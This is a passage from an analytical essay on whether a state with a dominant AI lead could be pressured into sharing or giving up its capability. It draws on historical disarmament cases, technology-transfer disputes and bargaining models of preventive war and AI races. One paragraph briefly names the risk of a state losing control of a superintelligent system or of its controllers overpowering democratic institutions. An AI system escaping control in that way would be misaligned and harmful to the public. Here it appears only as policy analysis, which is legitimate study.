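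Foreign governments had sanctioned South Africa for years, mostly over apartheid. They had also pressed it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1977 American and Soviet pressure stopped it from preparing a nuclear test, but it still built nuclear bombs. By 1990 its reasons for having them had changed. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to bring the country out of isolation as he negotiated an end to white rule. Many observers suspect that his government also did not want to leave the weapons to a black successor. Sanctions contributed to the wish to end isolation, but nobody set a deadline or made a specific threat, so the case is weak evidence about whether states can be forced to disarm. It is better evidence about inspection, because South Africa was able to satisfy outsiders by cooperating and providing good records, even though it had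 destroyed the bombs in secret.

Ukraine inherited its nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. About 1,900 strategic warheads and a larger number of short-range ones were on its soil, more than Britain, France and China had combined. But Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine had the engineers and missile factories to try to take over the weapons, but that would have taken time and money, and Russia might have tried to stop it.

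Ukraine sent the short-range nuclear weapons to Russia within months. Its parliament bargained hard over the rest, and the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents did not sign a deal until January 1994. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power stations to make up for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help to pay. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

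Washington pressed Ukraine to disarm by making good relations and aid depend on it. But Ukraine had announced in July 1990, before it was independent and before anybody had offered it anything, that it intended to have no nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion had turned many Ukrainians against everything nuclear, and the economy was collapsing. Much of the two years was spent negotiating what Ukraine would get in return.

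### Libya and Syria

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programmes. It had been under American or international sanctions for much of the previous three decades, mainly because of its support for terrorism. *Libya's renunciation of NBC weapons and missiles*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that American officials set out their conditions in contacts from 2002 onwards. They wanted Libya to reach a settlement over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, stop supporting terrorism, and renounce its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in a way that others could check. In March 2003, around the start of the invasion of Iraq, the head of Libyan intelligence approached the British. Nine months of secret negotiations followed before the announcement, according to NTI's *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament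 a Success*.

The nuclear part then took about six weeks. By late January 2004, inspectors had listed the sensitive components and supervised their removal by the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. This was fast partly because there was little to remove. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Iraq War Timeline* notes that the IAEA found only a pilot enrichment unit and no enriched uranium, and put the country years away from a bomb. The chemical weapons took far longer. Libya had not finished destroying its mustard gas when civil war broke out in 2011. The new authorities then found stocks that the old government had never declared, and the last precursor chemicals left the country in 2016.

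Why Libya agreed is still in dispute. SIPRI records that Bush administration officials thought the outcome vindicated their tough approach to weapons proliferation, and the timing fits that view. But Libya had already been looking for a way out of isolation, and American diplomats who held secret talks with it in 1999 later said it was willing to discuss its weapons even then. Sanctions had hurt its oil industry, and the weapons programme had cost a great deal and produced no weapon. NTI concludes that diplomatic "carrots and sticks" mattered a lot but does not claim they explain everything. The war in Iraq may well have hurried a decision that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was already inclined to make.

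The effect of the threat is easier to isolate in Syria. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus, and the United States and France prepared air strikes. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to hand over its chemical weapons, and the strikes did not take place. President Bashar al-Assad had previously shown no interest in giving up these weapons. The plan also benefited him, because it spared his forces and made him a necessary partner while it lasted.

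The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the treaty banning chemical weapons, had to work in Syria during a civil war. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria was established on 16 October 2013, and the first chemicals left the country in early January 2014. Barnes (2014), in *The Last of Assad's Known Chemical Weapons Are Now Out of Syria*, describes missed deadlines and fighting around Damascus that delayed the last consignment until June, when it was loaded onto a Danish ship. Over 30 countries took part, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Removal of all declared chemicals from Syria a major achievement* (2014).

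Several of the difficulties were unrelated to the war. Syria refused to pay for the destruction, and the Arms Control Association's *Syrian Chemical Weapons Destruction* says other countries were very reluctant to have the stockpile destroyed on their territory. The United States therefore fitted out a merchant ship, the Cape Ray, and its crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of the stockpile at sea in 42 days. The OPCW also verified the destruction of 13 installations for making, mixing and filling chemical weapons. In January 2016, according to NDTV, the OPCW announced that all the weapons Syria had declared had been destroyed.

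The deal removed a large arsenal from Syria in nine months, but the government could still carry out chemical attacks. Outsiders could weigh and track every drum of the roughly 1,300 tonnes that Syria declared, but not anything it left off the list. Investigators later attributed further sarin attacks to the government, including one that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that no disarmament plan could have removed from the country. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have had some part in the programme.

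### Iran and North Korea

The Security Council first ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment in July 2006. Iran instead built thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and serious bargaining began only in 2013. By then sanctions had cut its oil exports by about half, and Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted. An interim deal in November 2013 froze the most worrying work in return for limited sanctions relief. A full agreement with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany took another 20 months, and Iran then carried out its main obligations within six months. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed around two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed all this in January 2016.

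The interim deal is the most instructive part for AI, because Iran had stopped advancing its nuclear program and negotiators could miss several deadlines without the program changing in the meantime. The United States withdrew from the full agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits, and a year later Iran began to exceed them. Its engineers had kept their knowledge, and it later enriched uranium to a higher level than it had before the agreement. Israel and the United States eventually bombed its plants.

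North Korea was poorer and more isolated than Iran, but it still built nuclear weapons. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the IAEA demanded access to two suspect sites. The American government considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex, but North Korean artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul. In October 1994 the two sides instead agreed that North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two modern reactors that were harder to use for weapons.

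North Korea's freeze on plutonium held for eight years. During that time, fuel deliveries ran late, the reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly started to enrich uranium, which the agreement had not put under inspection. The agreement collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment in 2002. In 2005, in another round of talks, North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb in October 2006 and had carried out six tests by 2017.

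The demands on North Korea failed even though the states making them were much stronger and offered it a lot in return. North Korea could already do unacceptable damage to South Korea without a nuclear weapon. China, its main trading partner, did not want the regime to collapse and never cut it off completely. North Korea's rulers also saw the bomb as the best guarantee of their own survival, which no amount of aid such as fuel oil could replace.

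### The Haber-Bosch process

After the First World War, France tried to obtain the Haber-Bosch process, which only Germany, its defeated enemy, had mastered. The process turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, the raw material for fertiliser and explosives. The German company BASF opened the first plant in 1913, and the process kept Germany's munitions factories going when war cut off its supply of Chilean nitrate. Gannon (2021) writes in *La refondation de l'industrie chimique française de l'azote* that in 1919 no other method could run on an industrial scale.

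The Treaty of Versailles gave France the formal rights it wanted to German chemical technology. One article let the Allies use German patents, and another gave Germany three months to disclose how it had made its explosives and poison gases (Gannon, 2020, *Une nouvelle industrie française face à l'Allemagne*). French troops occupied the bank of the Rhine where BASF's main works stood, and French experts toured the works. The company's chemists received them politely but refused to answer questions that were too precise. The patents were of little use without the chemists' practical knowledge, which the French called *tours de main*, or tricks of the hand.

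So France paid BASF for its help. Carl Bosch, who ran BASF, had come to Versailles with the German delegation, and he is said to have climbed over the wall of its compound one night to open talks with a French official. On 11 November 1919 he signed an agreement with Georges Patart, the head of the French explosives service. BASF would teach the French to run the process and help them build a plant. France would pay 5 million francs in two instalments, plus a royalty on each kilogram of nitrogen for 15 years from the day output reached 30 tonnes. According to Gannon, the bargain also let the German factories survive, although France had called for the destruction of all of Germany's arms plants before the peace talks. When senators asked Patart in 1924 why the state had bought patents that it already had the right to use, he answered that it had bought the knowledge of how to use them. He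 added that American and British attempts to do without BASF's help had failed.

Britain got the process through stolen blueprints. Meinzer (1998), in *"Productive Collateral" or "Economic Sense?"*, a history of BASF under French occupation, says that inspections of the plants had brought the British no tangible benefit. Two former employees then sold the blueprints to the company Brunner, Mond.

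French factories did not produce ammonia by the German method until 1927, mainly because of decisions made in France rather than by BASF. French industrialists had asked for the agreement in 1919, but several of them then invested in rival processes. *The new chemistry of nitrogen during the inter-war years* (2014) reports that Air Liquide and Saint-Gobain set up a joint company to exploit a process invented by Georges Claude, who was French, while Kuhlmann used an Italian one. Two more partners left because the government wanted the German process kept far from the German border. In April 1924, parliament created a state company to use the process because private firms had refused to, according to *The French Nitrogen Industry during the Interwar Period* (Llopart, 2021). The company made its first ammonia three years later.

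BASF kept expanding in the meantime. Patart told French engineers in 1922 that its two plants would soon fix 300,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, more than four times what France had used annually before the war. The transfer gave France its own nitrogen industry but did not bring it up to BASF's level.

BASF also had reason to regret some of its bargaining. It and its German partners made a similar agreement to help the French dye industry in return for a fixed sum and half of the profits over 25 years, but they received only the fixed sum. Kuhlmann, which took over the French side of the contract in 1923, said that there had been no profits and then refused to recognise the agreement. The Germans could not take back the methods they had already explained.

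Model weights would be much easier to use than BASF's patents, because a recipient with enough chips can run a finished model without knowing how anyone trained it. But building the successor takes the kind of practical knowledge that BASF's chemists kept to themselves, and the leading nation could comply fully with a demand for weights while still withholding that knowledge.

### Flu samples and vaccine patents

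In the dispute over flu viruses, the weaker party made the demand. For decades, the World Health Organization (WHO) had collected virus samples from its members and passed them to laboratories and vaccine makers. In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. According to *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, it objected that companies used the samples to develop and patent vaccines it could not afford. Irwin explains in *Indonesia and Global Health Diplomacy* that Indonesia had leverage because it had the most confirmed human cases and deaths of any country. Researchers needed its samples to track how the virus was changing, and experts feared that a pandemic was close.

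Indonesia also had a commercial interest. It was looking for a vaccine for its own population, and Fidler (2007) describes the decision as a turn from the WHO to a deal with a pharmaceutical company. The company, the American firm Baxter, told Intellectual Property Watch in March 2007 that it had signed a memorandum with Indonesia but had received no samples (*Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness in Global System*, 2007).

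The WHO's members negotiated a framework from May 2007 to April 2011. According to PRIF, a German peace research institute, it gave equal weight to sharing benefits and sharing viruses. Vaccine makers that use the system now promise the WHO part of their output in a future pandemic and help fund the system. They kept their patents and factories. Indonesia won a change in the rules by withholding something others needed, which some states could also do in AI. But the change took four years and did not give Indonesia the means to make its own vaccine.

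The countries campaigning for access to COVID-19 vaccine technology had much less they could withhold in return. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property rights on products for fighting the pandemic. India's large vaccine industry stood to gain, and both countries feared that richer ones would buy up the supply, which they did. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed the proposal. The United States switched to supporting a waiver in May 2021, but only for vaccines. The organisation decides by consensus, so a few opponents could delay an agreement, and the decision reached in June 2022 was much narrower than the proposal. It made vaccine patents easier for developing countries to override for five years but did not cover trade secrets.

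By June 2022 the world had more vaccine than it could distribute, and no government is known to have used the decision to produce any. The delay alone would have made the decision nearly useless, and it would not have given anyone the manufacturing methods either. Moderna, an American producer, had said in 2020 that it would not enforce its patents during the pandemic. But the company would not help a South African laboratory working with the WHO, which had to reconstruct Moderna's vaccine from public information.

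### What the successes have in common

In every disarmament that went at all well, the target was much weaker than the states pressing it or the state whose weapons it held. Germany and Iraq had lost wars, Syria could not have stopped American air strikes, and Ukraine depended on Russian fuel and Western money. But weakness is far from sufficient, since North Korea was also much weaker than the states pressing it and did not disarm. The outcome seems to depend on whether the target can seriously harm those who threaten it. By that measure, North Korea was stronger than Iraq or Libya long before it had a bomb.

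The successes also involved things that people could count. Ukraine's warheads had serial numbers, and Syria's declared chemicals sat in drums that inspectors could weigh. Where the target could keep a second stock or method out of the count, it often did, as with German rifles, Syrian sarin and North Korean uranium. South Africa was an exception. It had destroyed the weapons themselves, but outsiders accepted its account because its production records were good and it had no wish to deceive them. Inspectors could count AI data centres, but a state could keep copies of a model file out of the count, as Germany did with rifles.

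Most of the target countries got something in return. Libya got out of isolation, Ukraine got fuel, and Syria escaped an attack. Germany got little except an end to the war and evaded the terms from the beginning. Iraq could not be sure of getting anything. These rewards don't fully explain the outcomes, since North Korea also received fuel, and Iran got sanctions relief that the next American president took away.

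None of these states had anything close to a dominant lead over those pressing it. Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal but could not fire it, while the two states that wanted it removed had larger arsenals that they could fire. Among the targets, BASF came closest to being a technological leader. German firms made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes in 1913, and BASF had no industrial rival in ammonia. Yet it was a company in a defeated country, with foreign soldiers at its gates, and it still managed to negotiate a sale in place of a seizure. The owner of a dominant AI capability would have BASF's advantage in knowledge without the defeat or the soldiers. The United States in 1946 is the only state with that kind of lead to have faced a demand to give up a weapon, and it kept the bomb.

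### How the choice of cases misleads

Famous cases are a poor sample because governments rarely demand what they have no hope of getting. Nobody has seriously tried to make the United States or Russia scrap its nuclear weapons by threatening it, so the table is missing their refusals, which would be the most relevant to a dominant AI lead. The record therefore makes threats against a strong state look more likely to work than they are.

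The historical record is also biased in the other direction, because pressure that works early leaves little for historians to write about. In the 1970s the United States got South Korea and Taiwan to drop work that could have led to nuclear weapons by hinting, mostly in private, that it might withdraw its protection. These were easier cases than Iran or North Korea because the programmes were small and the targets were allies. They suggest that states which want to stop an AI leader would do better to act before its lead is large, although they may have the least evidence at that stage that they need to act.

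A success rate would not be meaningful with only eleven cases and motives as mixed as Libya's. The durations are more useful because they show that a frightened or defeated government can agree within days, and that removing even a modest arsenal with the owner's cooperation usually takes months.

### What happened to Libya and Ukraine

In March 2011, a little over seven years after Libya renounced its weapons, NATO members began bombing Gaddafi's forces to protect rebels and civilians. Within days, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. The rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

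It is unfair to accuse the negotiators of 2003 of tricking Libya into disarming, because they had no such plan. Nobody knows whether Libya would have had a bomb by 2011, since it had been years away and was not good at building one. But leaders asked to disarm have reason to refuse even if they don't suspect a trick. The governments they are negotiating with will change, a new crisis may come, and by then they will have nothing left to threaten with.

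Ukraine's experience is worse. Russia, one of the states that had promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. The memorandum did not oblige the United States or Britain to fight for Ukraine or to send it aid. They did not fight, but they sent weapons and money on a very large scale.

Ukraine had fairly strong reasons to give up its warheads in the 1990s, though some Ukrainians and a few Western scholars conclude that it should have kept them. It could not have fired them without first breaking Moscow's control over them, and its economy was in ruins. Trying to take control might have lost it Western support and provoked the Russian attack that the warheads were meant to prevent. Giving them up could have been right at the time even if the promises Ukraine received were worth very little.

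The benefits that arrived were those delivered as the warheads left. Russia sent the reactor fuel, and the United States paid for much of the dismantling. The promises about later conduct failed, as they did for Iran in 2018 and for the German dye makers after they had taught their competitors. A government with a dominant AI capability would know this history and would be giving up far more than Libya, which had mustard gas and centrifuge parts but no bomb.

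## Why a leader might yield, refuse or be attacked

Libya and Ukraine gave up weapons and then had to rely on other states' promises. If an AI leader keeps a dominant capability, the other states instead have to rely on the leader's promise not to use it against them. If they don't believe the promise, they may attack while they still can. Theories of bargaining explain when an attack would be rational and when the leader would do better to yield first.

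### War as a failed bargain

Schelling wrote in 1960 that most "conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations". Two states that fight over a province destroy part of its value. If one of them has a 70% chance of winning, both would usually do better if it got about 70% of the province without a war. States sometimes fight anyway, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war. It starts from three explanations that the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995.

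One explanation is secrecy, because a state knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does and may gain by exaggerating them. The opponent has to choose between offering too much and risking a war, and it will generally accept some risk. Secrecy would be a serious problem with AI, because a leader that demonstrated a model to prove its strength might also show its rivals what to steal.

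Some disputes are over things that are hard to divide, and being the only state with a dominant AI capability seems to be one of them. Powell doesn't accept this difficulty as a separate cause of war. Since fighting is destructive, both sides would still prefer some agreement to war, such as a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the prize equals its chance of winning the war. But neither side can rely on the lottery, because the loser could refuse to hand over the prize.

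Powell describes a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it. No court or police force can hold a powerful state to its word. The rising state may sincerely offer generous terms while it is weak, but it will want better terms once it is much stronger. Its opponent can foresee this and may fight now to secure what it can. Powell finds the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind preventive attacks, surprise attacks by states that fear being hit first, and wars over places that bring military strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

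Better information can make a war of this kind more likely. In Powell's account, Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted, and fought once it was fairly confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Good intelligence about an AI leader could likewise calm its rivals or convince them that they had to act.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why AI would make a leader's promises especially hard to believe. A country's conduct today is weak evidence of how it would behave with far more power. Penalties that look heavy now, such as losing a large sum of money, might seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer. Its government could also change, or the same officials could become more ambitious as domination became possible.

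### A small model of the decision to attack

A simplified version of Powell's argument shows how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 in each period. The lagging state would win a war today with probability *p* and a war in the next period or later with a lower probability *q*. The winner keeps everything for good, but the war lowers the lagging state's payoff by *c* in every period from then on, whoever wins. The lagging state values a gain in the next period at *d* times the same gain now, or nine-tenths as much if *d* = 0.9.

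If the lagging state attacks today, it can expect *p* − *c* in this period and every later one, which adds up to

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *d*)

If it stays at peace, the most the leader can give it today is everything, worth 1. From the next period on, the leader is stronger and will concede only what the lagging state could get by fighting at that point. This is *q* − *c* per period, or nothing if the cost of war is higher than *q*. The best possible peace is therefore worth

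1 + *d* × max(*q* − *c*, 0) / (1 − *d*)

The lagging state prefers to attack whenever the first amount is larger than the second. The table shows this comparison for a state whose chance of winning falls from *p* = 0.5 to *q* = 0.15, with *d* = 0.9.

| Cost of war per period (*c*) | Value of attacking today | Value of the best possible peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.45 | Attack |
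| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 | Attack |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |
| 1 | −5 | 1 | Peace |

When war losses are low, at *c* = 0.1, the lagging state attacks even if the leader offers it everything. The offer lasts only one period, and after that the lagging state would get 0.05 per period instead of the 0.4 it could expect from fighting today. With these values, a much smaller shift than the one in the table would also make attack the better choice, since it is enough for the lagging state's chance of winning to fall suddenly from 0.5 to anything below about 0.43.

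A lead that grows over several rounds of bargaining is much less dangerous than one that grows just as large between one round and the next. Suppose the lagging state's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.15 over five periods, through 0.44, 0.37, 0.29 and 0.20. At each step the leader could offer enough to make peace at least as good as war, so a rational lagging state would never have to attack.

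The lagging state may also prefer to attack without being sure that the shift is coming. At *c* = 0.1, if it will find out only when it is too late to act, it prefers to attack once it puts the chance of the shift above about 19%. At *c* = 0.3 the threshold rises to about 44%. Patell and Guest note that rivals of the United States may doubt that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is close to getting one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. Such doubts make peace easier to keep, but when *c* is low they have to be strong to prevent an attack.

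### Nuclear-armed rivals

In a war between the United States and China or Russia, nuclear retaliation could easily do the attacker more harm than victory was worth. That would put *c* above *p* and make the value of attacking negative. In the model, a state in this position does not attack even if it expects to get nothing later.

The same cost weakens the lagging state's bargaining position. At *c* = 0.45 an attack is worth 0.5 to that state, so the leader can satisfy it by conceding half of what is in dispute for one period and nothing afterwards. At *c* = 1 the leader doesn't have to offer anything. An AI leader therefore has a good reason to refuse demands from a state that would ruin itself by attacking.

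The model leaves out ways that nuclear-armed states can threaten each other. Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, compares a crisis between two nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even some nuclear damage. The side with the weaker army can still raise the bid, so the result depends at least as much on how strongly each side cares about the issue as on its military strength. In a dispute over AI, both sides might care about as much as a state can, because a lagging government might believe that its survival was at stake and the leader would be defending its greatest advantage.

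Fearon doubts that the stakes would be that high. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, would probably not give a country a reliable way to disarm a nuclear rival. The attack would take thousands of uncertain steps against submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores, and the attacker could never rehearse all of it. The defender could add decoys or hide bombs inside the attacker's country. Near-perfect missile defence would face similar countermeasures. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still deter invasion, so it has less to gain from attacking first.

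But governments act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume, and the model is very sensitive to a lagging government's fears. It assumes that the worst peace is worth zero, but a government that expects the leader to overthrow it may value peace at less than zero. If it expects a future worth −0.1 per period, then at *c* = 0.45 the value of the best peace falls from 1 to 0.1, which is less than the 0.5 from attacking. At *c* = 1, it would have to expect a future worse than about −0.67 per period before it preferred to attack. Strong nuclear deterrence therefore makes a preventive attack much less likely but cannot rule it out.

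The model leaves out other things that could change the result:

- **Attacks short of war.** The lagging state can only fight an all-out war or do nothing. Sabotage of a data centre might cost it much less. Some strategists expect rivals to rely on that threat, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.
- **An attack by the leader.** In the model the rising side always wants peace while its strength grows. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the standard theories predict this too, although Germany and Japan were rising states when they went to war in the Second World War.
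- **The cost of keeping up.** Powell shows that a state may prefer war if it would otherwise have to spend heavily on its defences forever. A country struggling to match the leader's spending on chips could reach the same conclusion.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who think it quite likely, at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the risk is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem. In the model, modest changes in the cost of war or in what the losing side fears are enough to reverse the answer, which may be one reason experts disagree.

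### Giving up power to avoid a war

A rising state could avoid the commitment problem by limiting how much stronger it becomes. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that most models of war let states bargain over territory or money but treat their military strength as fixed. His model lets them also bargain over the military resources that determine each side's chance of winning. In the basic version, war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising state hands over enough strength now to make its promises about the future believable.

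Sharing or destroying an AI capability could in principle remove the motive for war. In the small model with *c* = 0.1, the lagging state attacks because its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.15. If the leader shares enough technology to keep that chance at 0.5, the lagging state will accept 0.4 per period, which is what it could expect from a war. Destroying the capability would also keep the chance at 0.5, but it would eliminate any value the technology had for other purposes.

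Even a leader that cares only about itself gains from sharing if the alternative is certain attack. Assume that war would lower the leader's payoff by 0.1 per period too. If the lagging state attacks, each side can expect a total payoff of 4. If the leader shares until the two are equally strong, the lagging state still gets 4 and the leader gets 6, because sharing avoids the damage of war.

The leader does even better if it refuses and nobody attacks. It then concedes nothing today and only 0.05 per period later, which leaves it with about 9.5. With these numbers, it should refuse unless it thinks the chance of an attack is at least 64%. Its rivals could have a rational plan to attack but fail to convince the leader of it, leading to a war that both sides would have made concessions to avoid. To convince the leader, they would have to reveal enough about their preparations to be believed,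 without making the attack easier to stop.

Chadefaux gives examples of states that bargained over their own strength. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962 before they had fully shifted the balance of power. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border. Germany declared war on France four days later, so the French example mainly shows that a government can offer such a concession and still be attacked.

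He also identifies several circumstances in which bargaining over power can fail, and most of them would apply to AI:

- **Third parties.** A leader that makes itself weaker to reassure one rival may become vulnerable to another. The United States could not share with China alone without considering Russia.
- **Domestic politics.** The people who would lose power may be able to block the deal. In the American case these would include the companies that own the models, and members of Congress who regard sharing as surrender.
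- **Capabilities that can't be moved in suitable amounts.** The basic model assumes that states can divide military strength as finely as they like. A leader can't hand over a useful fraction of a model's weights.
- **Unequal patience.** Bargaining can break down if one side cares more about the future than the other does.

The basic model also assumes that military resources have no value except in war. That is nearly true of cannons but not of AI, which businesses already depend on.

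Sharing gives the recipient more in the dispute that led to the transfer and also makes it stronger in every later dispute, whether over trade, territory or AI itself. In the model, the leader concedes 0.05 per period if it keeps its advantage, but 0.4 per period indefinitely if it shares. The recipient could use its new strength to demand still more. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which each concession strengthens the side that receives it and so leads to another demand. Fearon found that the two sides could still avoid war, because the side making the demands would keep each one small enough to accept. Chadefaux shows that this result depends on both sides being equally patient.

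A leader therefore has reason to worry about even a small first concession. It may prefer a freeze to sharing, because a freeze gives its rivals nothing to use in a later dispute, and the leader could resume its work if they broke the bargain.

### How often compellent threats work

The best-known statistics on compellence come from Todd Sechser, an American political scientist. He collected more than 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. He left out deterrent threats. Fewer than half of the threats he counted succeeded.

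Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used these cases in 2013 to test whether nuclear weapons make threats more effective. They counted a threat as successful only if the target complied without large-scale fighting. By that measure, nuclear-armed states succeeded roughly 20% of the time and other states roughly 32% of the time. Nuclear-armed states may take on harder cases, which could explain the gap. But after allowing for other differences between the cases, they still found no sign that nuclear weapons helped. They argue that a nuclear threat is a poor way to take something from another state, because carrying it out could destroy the thing in dispute and would badly damage the attacker's own interests.

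Other researchers dispute this. Matthew Kroenig, also writing in 2013, studied crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the one with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He measured success across the whole crisis, so his results include states that defended what they already had. Nuclear weapons could be very useful for that kind of defense but do little to make another state disarm. Fearon's example of North Korea fits this reading, since the United States failed to disarm it despite having thousands more warheads.

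Sechser has also tried to explain why threats from strong states fail so often. A state that gives in to a much stronger one has reason to expect another demand, so it may resist the first to discourage the second. An AI leader asked to surrender part of its capability would have the same worry, especially if doing so would make the states demanding it much stronger.

These figures are averages over very different disputes, many of them about borders or troops and none about a technology like AI. Like the disarmament cases, they probably overstate the chance that a demand against an AI leader would succeed. The states making threats in Sechser's data were usually stronger than their targets, whereas here a coalition of weaker states would be asking a much stronger one to share or destroy the source of its strength.

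### Whether racing defeats itself

A government might yield without a threat if it concluded that winning the AI race was too dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States should reach this conclusion from the same assumptions used to justify racing. They discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first.

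If both assumptions are true, they argue, a race brings three dangers. Rivals that see an American project as a threat to their survival may attack it, perhaps with conventional weapons or cyberattacks to limit the risk of nuclear war. The United States might also lose control of a system that is, by assumption, stronger than any army. The few people who control the system could overpower the democratic institutions it was meant to protect. The assumptions also make loss of control more likely, because a decisive lead would probably require very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop safeguards.

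Katzke and Futerman also see a problem with keeping the project secure. If rivals can steal the weights and research, they can keep pace and erase the American lead, but if they can't, they have a stronger reason to attack. The problem is serious but less stark in practice, because a rival might steal too little to catch up but enough to hope that it could, and that hope could keep it from attacking.

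Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that states could keep an agreement even if they couldn't check compliance perfectly.

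The result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that payoff is 9, a state does better by holding back only if the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If it is above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each state does better by racing even if it trusts the other to hold back.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have made that question explicit. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost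 *k* for the added danger, which covers accidents, misuse and war. (RAND's own letter for this cost is *c*.) The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *k*

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating while the other does not. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 2.4. A shared cost of 2 is too low to prevent the race. With a cost of 3, mutual restraint becomes stable, and the situation closely resembles Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. In either case, once one country accelerates, the other does best to follow, because it will bear the cost whether or not it follows.

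In these terms, Katzke and Futerman claim that *k* is very large. But their starting assumption, that the winner gains a decisive military advantage, also makes *A* − *B* very large. The assumption raises both sides of the inequality and doesn't determine which rises more. Racing is self-defeating if the probable damage from war, loss of control and the collapse of democracy outweighs what a state gains by improving its chance of coming first. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons to expect serious damage, but they don't estimate it, and they explicitly take no position on how likely loss of control is.

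Whether restraint is the better choice depends heavily on the estimates. In an example from their own paper, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so on those figures it should race. Restraint becomes better only if an agreement can bring the chance of a Chinese system below 10%, or if the other dangers of racing, which the example leaves out, outweigh the difference. Their case for restraint therefore depends more on verifying compliance with an agreement than they suggest.

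In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in each period and earn money from AI until one of them builds AGI. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely in any given period and if the normal pace brings better returns in the meantime. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat becomes less effective as AGI comes closer, because a country that cheats may win before the other can punish it.

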